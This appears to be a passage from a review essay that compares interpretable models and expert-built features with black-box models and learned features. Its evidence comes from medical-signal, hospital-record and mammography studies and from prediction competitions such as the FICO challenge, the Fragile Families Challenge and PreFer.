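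Even the smaller models were far from readable. For each laboratory test, Roe and colleagues calculated five statistics for each of 48 hours, which gives 240 inputs per test. When the models used only laboratory tests, the clinicians' selection reduced the number of weights that logistic regression used from 1,058 to 614, which is still more than a doctor could check. The study shows that experts can discard most of the tests with little loss of accuracy, but its "simple" model is simple only in its mathematical form. The experts made their selection once and did not revise it after seeing how the models performed.

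### Borrowing features from a black box

*Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2020) describes SAFE, a method that extracts features from a complex model, without domain experts, and uses them in a simple one. SAFE first fits the complex model. For each numerical feature, it then sets that feature to the same value in every row, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values to get a curve of how the average prediction changes with the feature. It divides the feature into ranges wherever the curve shifts, merges categories that the model treats alike, and fits a logistic regression to the new yes-or-no features.

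In a credit risk dataset, for example, SAFE grouped loans by length into up to 12 months, 12 to 30 months, and longer. The estimated risk was higher in each successive group. On one split of the data, the new features raised the AUC of logistic regression from 0.78 to 0.79 and reduced the number of weights from 49 to 25. Over all ten splits, though, the average AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.77.

Gosiewska and Biecek tested the method on 30 datasets and found no statistically significant difference in AUC between the complex models and the logistic regressions built from them. This does not prove that the models are equally good, and the detailed results are much more uneven. The table shows some of these results, with boosted trees as the complex model.

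| Dataset | Logistic regression, raw features | Boosted trees, raw features | Logistic regression, SAFE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Speech sounds (phoneme) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Electricity prices | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Eye state from EEG | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Gina_agnostic | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

On 23 of the 30 datasets, logistic regression on raw features was within 0.02 of the tuned boosted trees or ahead of them, which left feature engineering little or no gap to close. On the other seven, the trees led by up to 0.17. SAFE closed most of the gap for the speech sounds, more than half for electricity prices and eye state, and almost none for gina_agnostic.

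Logistic regression scored lower with the new features than with the raw features on 15 of the datasets, and higher on only nine. On tic-tac-toe, its score fell from perfect to mediocre. An analyst could avoid such losses by testing both sets of features on held-out data and keeping the better one.

The boosted trees in this study were a weak baseline. Gosiewska and Biecek limited each tree to a single split, so each tree used only one feature and their sum was an additive model, which cannot represent interactions between features. A support vector machine can, and on the artificial dataset monks-problems-1 it scored a perfect 1.00, against 0.70 for logistic regression. SAFE raised logistic regression only to 0.71, because it recodes one feature at a time and cannot add interactions to the model.

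The study tests three of the four combinations of model and features, omitting the complex model on engineered features. The origin of the features also matters for Rudin's argument, because where SAFE succeeded, its features came from automatically probing a complex model, not from a person reading a simple one. This supports Murdoch and colleagues' view that analysts can learn useful things from a black box after fitting it. But SAFE copies whatever the complex model has learned from one feature at a time, including the mistakes, and it cannot detect that a value of 0 means a missing test or that a column contains information from the future.

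## Comparisons on medical signals, images and hospital records

A single reading in a heart trace, like a single pixel in an X-ray, means nothing on its own. A standard heart trace, or electrocardiogram (ECG), records 12 voltages at once, so ten seconds at 400 readings per second for each voltage yields 48,000 numbers. The 3,000th number might fall on a heartbeat in one patient and between beats in another, so a scoring system could not sensibly assign points based on its value.

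A person or a program therefore has to build features from the readings. For example, software can find the heartbeats and measure the gaps between them. Suppose one patient's gaps are 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.80 seconds, and another's are 0.62, 1.05, 0.71 and 0.82. Both hearts beat 75 times a minute on average, but the standard deviation of the gaps is 0.007 seconds for the first patient and 0.16 for the second. Irregular gaps can be a sign of atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, so a scoring system could use the standard deviation as a feature.

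Deep networks build their own features. A convolutional network slides small patterns of weights, called filters, along a trace or across an image, so it can detect a shape wherever it occurs. Later layers combine simple shapes into larger ones. Training adjusts the filters to reduce the prediction error, and nobody has to name what they detect.

### Why learned features won in image recognition

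Until 2012, most image recognition systems used features that researchers had designed, such as counts of the edges pointing in each direction within a small patch. That year Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network in the ImageNet competition, which allowed five guesses at the main object in a photograph. Their network was wrong on 15.3% of images, while the best rival, which used hand-built features, was wrong on 26.2%. Within a few years nearly all entrants used networks. *Evaluating Progress on Machine Learning for Longitudinal Electronic Healthcare Data* (Bellamy, Beam and Celi, 2020) reports that the best error rate had fallen to 1.3% by then.

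The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods that can use ever more computing power eventually overtake systems built on human knowledge. He cites chess, Go, speech and vision, where building in researchers' knowledge helped at first but progress then stalled. If medicine follows the same course, expert features that match a neural network today may fall behind once hospitals have more data and faster computers.

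Sutton's examples had advantages that much of medicine lacks. A Go program can generate data by playing millions of games against itself, whereas data on a rare disease are limited by the number of patients. Recognising objects in photographs also involves much less noise than predicting what will happen to patients. Sutton's argument is about performance and does not address whether a doctor can check the result. If he is right, networks should improve relative to expert features as the data grow, which medical studies can test.

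### Heart traces

Zvuloni, Read and colleagues (2022), in *On Merging Feature Engineering and Deep Learning*, compared the two approaches on 2.3 million ECG recordings from a telehealth network in Minas Gerais, Brazil. They computed up to 557 features per recording, mostly measures of rhythm and wave shape, and included 16 facts that patients reported about themselves. A random forest used these features, a deep network used the raw recording, and a third model used both.

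| Task | Measure | Engineered features | Deep network | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing six rhythm and conduction disorders | Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Predicting atrial fibrillation within five years | AUC | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Estimating the patient's age | Share of variation explained | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 for a model that finds every case without a false alarm. The test set for diagnosis had only 827 traces. Each disorder appeared in 11 to 35 of them, and 12 traces showed more than one disorder, so the small differences in the first row mean little. The difference for age is large, with an average error of 10.6 years for the random forest and 6.3 for the network.

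Zvuloni and colleagues also varied the number of training traces. For diagnosis, the engineered features reached their best result with 100,000 traces, and the network needed 500,000 to match it. For predicting atrial fibrillation, the engineered features had an AUC of 0.85 with 100,000 traces, and the network needed about 700,000 to overtake them. Only 806,000 traces were available, so the study could not show how much the network would outperform the features with more data. This fits Sutton's prediction, but few hospitals have 700,000 labelled traces.

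The network estimated age better than the handcrafted features did at every training size. Zvuloni and colleagues suggest this is because cardiologists designed the features to detect heart disease, not to estimate age. If so, the amount of data mattered less here than whether experts knew what to look for. *Quantifying cardiovascular wellbeing through ECG age* disputes the result and reports that newer handcrafted features can compete with deep networks at this task. The gap may therefore partly reflect which features Zvuloni and colleagues chose.

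It is also unclear whether combining the two kinds of features helps. In earlier work on the same data, Biton and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Zvuloni's, used features from a network pretrained to recognise atrial fibrillation. These features alone predicted future cases with an AUC of 0.82. Adding engineered features raised the AUC to 0.91, higher than all three models in the table. Zvuloni and colleagues attribute this result to the pretraining, but that doesn't explain why the learned features did so much worse on their own.

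The random forest is itself a black box, so the study compares two sources of features and doesn't show how a readable model would have done with either.

### Hospital records

Hospital records fall between tables and raw signals. Each diagnosis code has a meaning, but a patient may have thousands of codes and measurements from different dates, so someone has to decide how to summarise them.

The networks that Rajkomar and colleagues trained on whole records also beat logistic regression on outcomes other than death. Their AUCs at the two hospital systems were 0.77 and 0.76 for readmission within 30 days, against 0.70 and 0.68 for the regressions, and 0.86 and 0.85 for stays of at least a week, against 0.76 and 0.74. But these regressions used short lists of chosen variables. A logistic regression in the paper's supplement used far more of the record and came within about 0.02 of the networks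 on all three outcomes, so most of the gap seems to have come from the extra information rather than the deep networks. That regression is still far too large for a doctor to read.

Bellamy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a public benchmark of intensive care records. Of the roughly 190 papers that had cited the benchmark, only 19 had used it unchanged. Those 19 and the original paper contained 210 comparable models, and the best scores had not risen significantly in three years. In predicting death in hospital, the most common type of network averaged an AUC of 0.850, not significantly higher than logistic regression's 0.834. The network was clearly better at identifying patients' diseases (0.770 against 0.738) and at predicting death within the next day (0.898 against 0.870). However, the benchmark's designers had reduced each record to 17 kinds of measurement, which left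 the networks little chance to find anything experts had overlooked.

Researchers have since built foundation models for hospital records. These are large networks trained on many patients' histories, for example by predicting the next event, and then adapted to a particular task. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reprints the following average AUCs from EHRSHOT, a public test set of hospital records.

| Tasks | Foundation model (CLMBR) | Boosted trees | Logistic regression |
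|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care admission, long stay, readmission | 0.824 | 0.774 | 0.719 |
| New diagnoses | 0.707 | 0.719 | 0.749 |

The foundation model was best at predicting the course of a hospital stay, and logistic regression was best at predicting new diagnoses. For coeliac disease, logistic regression scored 0.758 and the foundation model scored 0.557, which is barely better than guessing. Such diagnoses are rare, so the score for each one is uncertain.

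Better features can change how the models rank. Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, used the same test set but grouped thousands of detailed codes into 388 standard categories, such as "ischaemic heart diseases" and "beta blockers". They counted how often each category appeared in the past year and before that, which gave 776 features. Models using these counts generally beat CLMBR, even on the outcomes where it had led, and slightly beat a system in which language models summarised the record. Gao and colleagues also tested only one visit per patient, so the grouping may not explain the whole change. They call the count-based approach interpretable, but only the counts are, because the models they fitted, boosted trees and a tabular foundation model, are black boxes.

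The categories in that study come from classifications that doctors and pharmacists had already agreed on, so no expert had to take part. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) takes this further by adding features from formal maps of medical knowledge. These features raised the AUC of boosted trees by 0.028, to 0.741. The paper contradicts itself on whether they helped logistic regression, a simpler model, reporting a gain of 0.010 in one sentence and a fall from 0.716 to 0.705 in another.

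*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (Pollet and McDermott, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against hand-picked features. It compares 12 methods on 40 tasks from two hospital databases. Half the tasks were clinically meaningful, such as predicting organ failure, and the other half involved predicting whether a randomly chosen code would appear in a patient's record within a set time. Boosted trees did best in all four combinations of database and task type. Their features came from software that summarised every code over many time windows, which produced 5,983,579 features for one database. Boosted trees that used a small, clinically curated set of features did much worse.

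But the curated feature set came from a 2017 study of deaths in intensive care, and Pollet and McDermott reused it for all 40 tasks. No clinician chose features for the other outcomes or revised the set after seeing a model's errors. McDermott also helped develop the method that ranked first and the foundation model that usually ranked second. AI coding agents rewrote all 12 methods for the study, so some may have performed below their best.

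Logistic regression on millions of the same kind of features was among the bottom three methods in every setting, unlike the large regression in the supplement to Rajkomar and colleagues' paper. One possible reason is that a regression with so many features depends heavily on how the analyst limits its weights.

Larger networks appear to strengthen the case for learned features. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) compares boosted trees with foundation models of three sizes. For six cancers and acute coronary syndrome, even the smallest foundation model had a higher AUC than the trees, and the two larger ones did better still. The largest model's AUC exceeded that of the better of two boosted-tree models by 0.034 for breast cancer and 0.188 for liver cancer. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025), a foundation model predicted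 several common cancers three years ahead better than boosted trees predicted them one year ahead. Sutton would expect these results, but boosted trees are also black boxes.

### Mammograms

Doctors have traditionally estimated a woman's risk of breast cancer from facts such as her age and family history, without using the mammogram. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* reports AUCs of 0.78 to 0.90 for a deep network at predicting cancer over one to five years, against 0.57 and 0.52 for two traditional models. *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis* describes a smaller gap in a study by Yala and colleagues, where logistic regression on standard risk factors had an AUC of 0.67, a network using mammograms 0.68, and the two combined 0.70. In both studies the models had different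 information, so neither isolates the accuracy lost by using a readable model.

Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, came closer to doing so. The team, which included Rudin, started from Mirai, a leading black-box network that predicts breast cancer from the four images of a routine screening. They replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other and found that Mirai then predicted a low risk, even for women with visible lesions. This suggested that Mirai relies on differences between the two breasts.

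AsymMirai uses the same kind of convolutional layers as Mirai but replaces the rest of the network with a simple comparison of the left and right breasts. It measures how much they differ at each location, takes the largest difference in each of two views, and averages the two to get a risk score. It can also outline where the largest difference occurs on the mammogram.

| Prediction period | AsymMirai | Mirai |
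|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 years | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 |

AsymMirai's AUC was lower by 0.04 or 0.05 over each of these periods, and the differences were statistically significant, though the paper describes the two models' performance as similar. AsymMirai did much better on women for whom it picked out nearly the same spot in successive examinations, with a three-year AUC of 0.92. But there were only 183 such women, about 2% of those with enough follow-up, and the researchers looked for this group after building the model.

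Donnelly and colleagues show three false alarms that the outlines helped to explain. In one woman, the image of one breast left out her implant, and in another, poor positioning had distorted the tissue. Mirai also gave two of the three women high scores, but with no indication of why. With AsymMirai, a radiologist can see where the difference between the breasts is greatest, but the model still measures that difference with convolutional layers, whose features nobody has named.

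*Mammo-FM* (2025) uses the same left-right comparison with features from a foundation model for mammograms, and trains the result partly to imitate Mirai's scores.

### Networks with named features

A concept bottleneck model goes further by making the network express its features in terms that experts use. It works in two steps:

concepts = g(image)

prediction = f(concepts)

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) graded arthritis from knee X-rays in two steps. A network first estimated ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A second model then used only those estimates to grade the arthritis on a four-level scale. The first network automates the kind of reading that a specialist does by eye for the 2HELPS2B seizure score. A doctor who disagrees with a finding can correct it, and the grade changes accordingly.

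The restriction did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. The typical error was between 0.42 and 0.44 of a level, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. Versions that learned the two steps separately matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. On photographs of 200 bird species, however, those versions got about 24% wrong, compared with 17% to 18% for the ordinary network, even though they used 112 named features such as wing colour. Radiologists already grade arthritis by findings like the ten in the study, so those findings contained nearly everything the model needed, while the bird features evidently left out some useful information.

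Training *g* requires labels for the concepts as well as the outcome. Koh and colleagues could use findings that radiologists had already recorded for a large research project, but most hospitals would have to pay for this labeling. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei and colleagues, 2021) showed that the estimated concepts can also carry information unrelated to their names. A score of 0.7 for "bone spur" might partly encode something else about the image, and a doctor would have no way to tell.

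Other networks compare a new image with stored examples, or prototypes. IAIA-BL, a model by Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), first classifies the edge of a breast lesion, because lesions with spiky edges are more often cancerous than those with smooth ones. It compares parts of the image with parts of past cases whose edge type a radiologist had labelled, and shows the doctor the matching parts. It then estimates the chance of cancer from the edge scores.

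Radiologists labelled the edge type of each lesion, and on a small share of the images they also marked the relevant pixels. During training, a penalty discouraged the network from using tissue outside those marks. Barnett and colleagues found that the network classified edges at least as accurately as a black box trained on the same images. That result applies to classifying edges, but a model that judges cancer only from a lesion's edge could still miss other signs.

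### When each kind of feature works better

Expert features hold up best when there are few cases and doctors already know which measurements reflect the disease. Heart rhythm disorders are a good example, since cardiologists define them by the same rhythms and wave shapes that the engineered features measure. In their review, *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026) similarly find that deep learning is most useful when the data are large and representative, and that traditional methods remain competitive with modest samples and clinically meaningful variables.

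Small samples are common in medicine. *Machine Learning Techniques for Developing Remotely Monitored Central Nervous System Biomarkers* (ZhuParris, de Goede et al., 2023) reviews 66 studies that monitored people with brain disorders through phones and wearable sensors. The studies had between 7 and 6,221 participants. According to the review, expert features are easy to explain but take time to build, often suit only one task or group of patients, and may miss complex patterns.

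Learned features have the advantage when experts don't have a good idea of what to measure, as with estimating age from heart traces, or when datasets are very large. Foundation models might extend that advantage to small samples because they first learn from other patients' records. But in the EHRSHOT results, this pretraining helped predict common events during a hospital stay, but not rare diagnoses, where the shortage of cases should have made it most useful.

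These comparisons test features based on what experts knew before anyone fitted the model. No cardiologist studied the errors in the age estimates and then proposed new features, which is the step iterative feature engineering relies on. The closest case is AsymMirai, where researchers found a useful feature by experimenting on a black box.

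## Prediction competitions

In a prediction competition, the organisers give every team the same data, keep the outcomes of some cases secret, and score the teams' predictions on those cases. Teams usually have weeks or months to create features, find faults in the data, drop an approach and start again. Unlike a comparison of algorithms on a fixed table, a competition therefore measures the result of a team's whole process. When many teams attempt the same task and all do badly, one researcher's lack of skill can't explain the result.

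Contestants mostly have only the files and a codebook, while the New York analysts could ask Con Edison's engineers about an odd reading. The organisers also fix the outcome to be predicted in advance, whereas the New York analysts redefined theirs as they learned more. Teams differ in skill, hours, features and models, so a win doesn't show which of these mattered. When accuracy alone decides the prize, teams gain nothing by keeping a model readable. They can also overfit to the interim leaderboard scores, though usually only slightly when the test set is large.

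### The FICO challenge

The credit-scoring company FICO launched its Explainable Machine Learning Challenge in December 2017. BigDATAwire (2018) lists Google, MIT, Oxford and Berkeley among the sponsors. The organisers asked teams to build a black-box model and explain it, according to the trade publication insideARM. FICO supplied records of 10,459 people who had applied for a home equity line of credit, a loan secured on a house. Teams had 23 features from each applicant's credit report and had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

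A team from Duke University that included Rudin submitted a readable model instead. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, describe what they call a two-layer additive risk model. It sorts the features into ten groups, such as missed payments, recent credit inquiries and the share of available credit in use. Each group has its own small scoring system, and a final one combines the ten results:

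group risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(points for the features in that group)))

overall risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁ × group risk 1 + … + b₁₀ × group risk 10)))

A loan officer can see that missed payments account for most of an applicant's risk, then open that group to see whether the cause was one recent lapse or several old ones. The team also used expert knowledge from FICO about whether each feature should raise or lower risk. For example, the model could not give an applicant a lower risk estimate because they had missed a payment more recently.

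*Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), by Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin, describes one team's experience in a prediction competition about lending. Within a week or two, the team found that deep networks and classical linear models differed in accuracy by less than 1%, which was within the margin of error. An interpretable model matched the best black box. The team decided that it would be wrong to build a black box for lending just to explain it, even though this decision probably meant losing the competition.

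Explanations, rather than accuracy, decided the winner. FICO says the winning team, from IBM, scored highest on how useful its explanations were to a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction, and on how quickly that person could read them. The Duke team received a separate FICO Recognition Award. The contest therefore did not independently rank the models by accuracy, and the near-tie comes from the Duke team's own tests.

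Rudin and Radin ask whether people outside this contest also use black boxes where they don't need them. FICO drew a different lesson, announcing that the winners had shown that complex algorithms "can also be explainable". But in *Explainable AI and the FICO Score*, an account of its research, the company agrees with Rudin on the main point, that highly predictive models need not be black boxes, "at least not in credit scoring".

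Most of the 23 features were summaries that the credit industry had refined over decades, such as the percentage of a person's accounts without a missed payment. One was a risk score that combined other information. The two kinds of model therefore tied after others had done most of the feature engineering, and they might not have tied on the original payment records.

### Building features automatically

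Other competitions give teams several linked tables to summarise themselves. A shop might have one table of customers, another of orders and a third of the items in each order. To predict which customers will return, a team has to turn these into one table with a row per customer.

James Max Kanter and Kalyan Veeramachaneni of MIT automated this step in *Deep Feature Synthesis* (2015). Their algorithm follows the links between tables and applies simple functions, such as the sum, mean, maximum or count, at each link. It then applies further functions to the results. Suppose a customer has placed two orders, one with items costing $5 and $7 and the other with a single item costing $20. The algorithm first adds up the prices in each order:

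SUM(item prices) = 12 and 20

It then averages these totals for the customer:

MEAN(SUM(item prices)) = (12 + 20) / 2 = 16

The new feature is the customer's average spending per order. With six functions at each of the two steps, the price column alone yields 36 features. Some are as easy to understand as this one, but others, such as the standard deviation of the lowest price per order, have no obvious use. A third table link would multiply the number again.

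Kanter and Veeramachaneni combined the algorithm with automatic model selection and tuning, and entered the system in three competitions to predict which school fundraising projects would do especially well, which shoppers would return to a seller, and which students would drop out of an online course. The system beat 615 of the 906 human teams. In its best result, it beat about 86% of teams and reached about 96% of the top score. It took two to 12 hours per competition, while many human teams had worked for months.

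Percentages of the top score make the system look closer to the winners than it was. If the winner has an AUC of 0.90, 96% of that is about 0.86. That gap of 0.04 is larger than most of the gaps between readable and complex models in the reoffending studies. The best human teams evidently found features or models that the system missed. The months the teams spent are calendar time, and nobody recorded how many hours they worked.

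The result is good evidence that a computer can do much of the routine work of summarising tables. The system fitted random forests to its features, so the result does not support the case for readable models. The system also could not bring in facts from outside the tables, which the engineers in New York did.

*Prediction Factory* (Sheni, Schreck and colleagues, 2018) tested a later, larger automated system that Kanter and Veeramachaneni worked on with colleagues. Twenty-two data scientists wrote 94 reports proposing prediction projects, and 26 experts chose which to fund. In head-to-head votes, reports from the fully automated version beat those from a less automated version 57.5% of the time. Both versions built the features automatically, so the experiment did not measure what people would have added by building their own.

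### The Fragile Families Challenge

Some competitions use data that experts have studied for decades. The Fragile Families study has followed children born in large American cities around 2000, about three quarters of them to unmarried parents, and researchers had used it in more than 750 journal articles. In 2017, its organisers had collected data on the children at age 15 but had not yet released them. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran a competition during this interval, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

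Participants received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age 9. They received the age-15 outcomes for half the families and had to predict them for the rest. The six outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether the family was evicted, whether the main caregiver was laid off, and whether the caregiver joined a job training programme. Between March and August, 160 teams submitted valid predictions. As on Kaggle, interim scores came from a separate part of the hidden data.

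Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions with this formula:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, and predicting the average of the training data for everyone has an R² of 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than the error from predicting the average, and an R² of 0.05 means it was about 2.5% smaller.

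The organisers compared the entries with a linear or logistic regression on four variables that a domain expert had chosen. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9. The best of the 160 entries did only slightly better than this baseline, and many did worse.

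The baseline is the kind of model Rudin recommends, and it nearly tied with the best entries. This is strong evidence against using a complex model for these outcomes, particularly because the teams could try any method. It is weaker evidence that readable models can capture complicated patterns, since no team found much of a pattern. The result also fits the theoretical argument that noise narrows the gap between simple and complex models.

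For every outcome, even the two most different sets of teams' predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the actual values. Averaging the teams' predictions barely improved accuracy. Some children, mostly those with unusually high or low grades, were hard for every team to predict.

The methods differed more in the labour they took than in their results. Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues report in *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff* that they won on three outcomes mainly with existing techniques, such as discarding features that hardly varied and filling in missing values. The team that best predicted material hardship used a statistical method to narrow the data to 339 variables, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2020). Another team wanted a hands-off approach that might find relationships theory had missed. *Variable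 Selection and Parameter Tuning for BART Modeling* (2019) reports that data processing took this team the most time and that the team's four ways of selecting variables gave nearly the same results.

### Asking experts which variables matter

In *Humans in the Loop*, Filippova, Gilroy and colleagues (2019) tested whether expert knowledge improved their predictions. They contacted the 786 people who had published research using the Fragile Families data, and 104 took part. The team showed each expert two possible predictors of an outcome such as grades and asked which would predict it better. Participants could also suggest new predictors for later participants to vote on. The team asked 700 laypeople recruited online the same questions. A predictor's score was the percentage of its pairings that it won.

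Filippova and colleagues used the answers in two ways. The first was to discard everything except the 271 variables that matched the predictors in the survey. The second was to keep other variables but make the model more willing to use the ones with high scores. They used a penalised regression, which in simplified form makes this sum as small as possible:

prediction error + λ × (p₁|b₁| + p₂|b₂| + …)

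Each *b* is a variable's weight, which the penalty pushes towards zero unless the variable reduces the error enough. Every *p* is normally 1, but Filippova and colleagues set it to 1 − score/100, so a variable that won 80% of its pairings had a *p* of 0.2.

Discarding variables made the predictions worse, and the expert scores made almost no difference. In comparable tests, models without any scores reduced the squared error by 5.39% relative to a baseline, compared with 5.29% for models with expert scores and 5.25% for models with laypeople's scores. The best approach by average error used all the variables and no human advice. It reduced the error by 7.67%, and the next best reduced it by 7.59%. When Filippova and colleagues ranked the approaches by median error across the six outcomes, the best one used expert scores with all the variables. The model without advice had done very badly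 on layoffs, so expert knowledge may protect against occasional failures, but one outcome is little evidence for that.

This is the most direct test of expert knowledge in these competitions, and its result is discouraging, but it covered only a small part of iterative feature engineering. The experts ranked broad concepts before anyone had fitted a model. They did not see a model's errors, correct the data or propose new calculations, even though about 74% of the values in the dataset were missing in a way that caused problems for prediction. Choosing among existing variables is also the task an algorithm can most easily do without experts. And since even the winning entries explained little of the variation in the outcomes, there was little improvement for expert advice to add.

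The four-variable baseline is compatible with these results. The expert who chose it discarded nearly every variable and lost little accuracy, but could use the earlier value of each outcome, which is usually one of its best predictors. The error with the 271 variables also differed from the error with the full dataset by only a few percentage points, too little to matter for most decisions about a family.

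### Predicting births in the Netherlands

A later competition, PreFer, provides better evidence on repeated rounds because the organisers published each team's successive attempts. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 participants tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. In the first phase, 41 teams submitted 69 models built on a survey with more than 30,000 variables. Only 987 people in the training data had known outcomes, and about 88 of the 395 people in the hidden test set had a child.

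The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted births that happened) and recall (the share of actual births that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Sivak and Stulp announced that Emily Cantrell and Hanzhang Ren built the winning survey model, which had a precision of 91%, a recall of 66% and an F1 of 0.76. Cantrell and Ren used boosted trees on 86 variables that they picked by hand, drawing on theories of why people have children.

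Teams could submit up to five times and saw their scores after each round. These are the F1 scores of five teams:

| How the team chose variables | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, from theory (the winners) | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | – | 0.76 |
| From a literature review, then by algorithm | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| From theory, later with statistical selection | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.68 | – | – |
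| By hand, later by testing each variable | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | – | – |
| By algorithm | – | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

The winners' scores rose steadily, but it is unclear how much of the rise came from repeated feature work. In the second round they added data from earlier years, recoding what people had said in 2017 to predict births from 2018 to 2020. In the third they added the partner's plans for children, and by the fifth they had added more facts about the partner and combined related survey answers into scales. These are good examples of features that come from knowing the subject. But the extra years of data also enlarged the training set, and the winners changed how they tuned the model, either of which could have raised the scores.

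Some of the other teams' scores rose and others fell. The team in the fourth row won a separate prize for interpreting its model, and its final score was slightly lower than its first. Because the test set contained so few births, the winners' 0.76 has a confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.83, and most of the smaller changes in the table could be due to chance. However, Sivak and colleagues retrained the winning model on 25 other divisions of the data and found that 0.76 was a typical score.

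PreFer's *The task, goal, and research questions* shows that the organisers had planned to compare theory-driven methods with data-driven ones. The best data-driven models, some with more than 1,000 variables, scored 0.71 or 0.72. Some theory-driven models scored higher, but others scored lower, including one with 75 variables chosen from fertility theories (0.62) and one designed to be easy to interpret, with only four kinds of information (0.64). Theory therefore helped the winners but did not reliably produce a better model.

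Hand-picked variables may be safer when a team has little data to test them on. One team had two models that scored almost equally well on its own test data, but both did much worse on the hidden test set. The first used about 250 variables chosen with little thought, and its F1 fell from about 0.93 to about 0.61. The second used about 60 carefully prepared variables and scored 0.64 on the hidden set.

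Most of the predictive power came from people's stated plans to have children. A logistic regression on a single feature, which combined whether people expected another child and how soon they wanted one, had an F1 score of 0.64, and only 38% of the submitted models beat it. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.89 for the winner. The AUCs are closer than the F1 scores partly because F1 depends on the cut-off above which a model predicts a birth. Several teams tuned their cut-off to raise their F1, while the baseline used a fixed cut-off of 0.5.

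When Sivak and colleagues removed all the questions about people's plans, the F1 score of the winning model, which used hand-picked variables, fell to 0.65. A leading data-led model fell from 0.71 to 0.54, even though it still had thousands of other variables. The winning model held up better, although the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

In the second phase, 12 teams used government registers covering about 6 million people. Cantrell and Ren won again with an F1 of 0.59, using boosted trees and about 100 hand-picked variables. A neural network trained on 19 million life histories scored 0.57. A language model given each person's life as a short biography also scored 0.57, but its developers attributed most of its performance to a boosted-tree prediction they had included in the text. The test set had over a million people, so even a difference of 0.02 is unlikely to be due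 to chance. A penalised logistic regression came last with 0.38, but it used different variables from the winner, so the competition does not show how a readable model would have done with the winners' features.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best score any model could achieve. They simulated people whose age, partnership and plans fully determined whether they tried for a child, so that only conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure were left to chance. Even a model given all three facts could reach an F1 of only 0.86 to 0.94 on the simulated survey, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The true limit is probably lower, because people also lose jobs, separate and change their minds.

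The winning model still fell short of that range. Combining the best models did not help, nor did adding variables from other teams' models. Scores hardly improved beyond about 1,000 training cases for the survey and 100,000 for the registers. But when Sivak and colleagues added the best register model's predictions as an input to a version of the winning survey model, its F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68, partly because the registers contained facts that the survey lacked.

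## What the work costs in hours and skills

Competition results show how accurate a team's features were, but rarely how long they took to build. Robinson, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) measured both in *RELBENCH*. They recruited a data scientist to engineer features by hand for 15 prediction tasks, recorded the hours, and compared the results with those of a neural network that builds its own features.

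### One data scientist and fifteen tasks

The data scientist had a master's degree in computer science from Stanford and five years' experience building models in finance. Each task came with a database of linked tables, such as a clothing retailer's customers, purchases and products. Robinson and colleagues fixed the order of the steps and put time limits on two of them.

| Step | What the data scientist did | Time |
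|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Plotted the data and looked for outliers | At most 4 hours |
| Ideas | Listed promising features with pen and paper | At most 1 hour |
| Computation | Wrote database queries to calculate the features | No limit |
| Fitting | Converted the results and ran a ready-made script that tuned boosted trees | No limit |
| Review | Checked which features mattered most | A few minutes, not counted |

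One task was to predict which of the retailer's customers would buy nothing in the following week. The customer's age was an easy feature because it was already a column in a table. A harder one was the average monthly sales of the items the customer had bought in the past week, which might separate people who follow trends from people with unusual tastes. Computing it required a chain of queries across several tables, and each query had to exclude data from after the prediction date.

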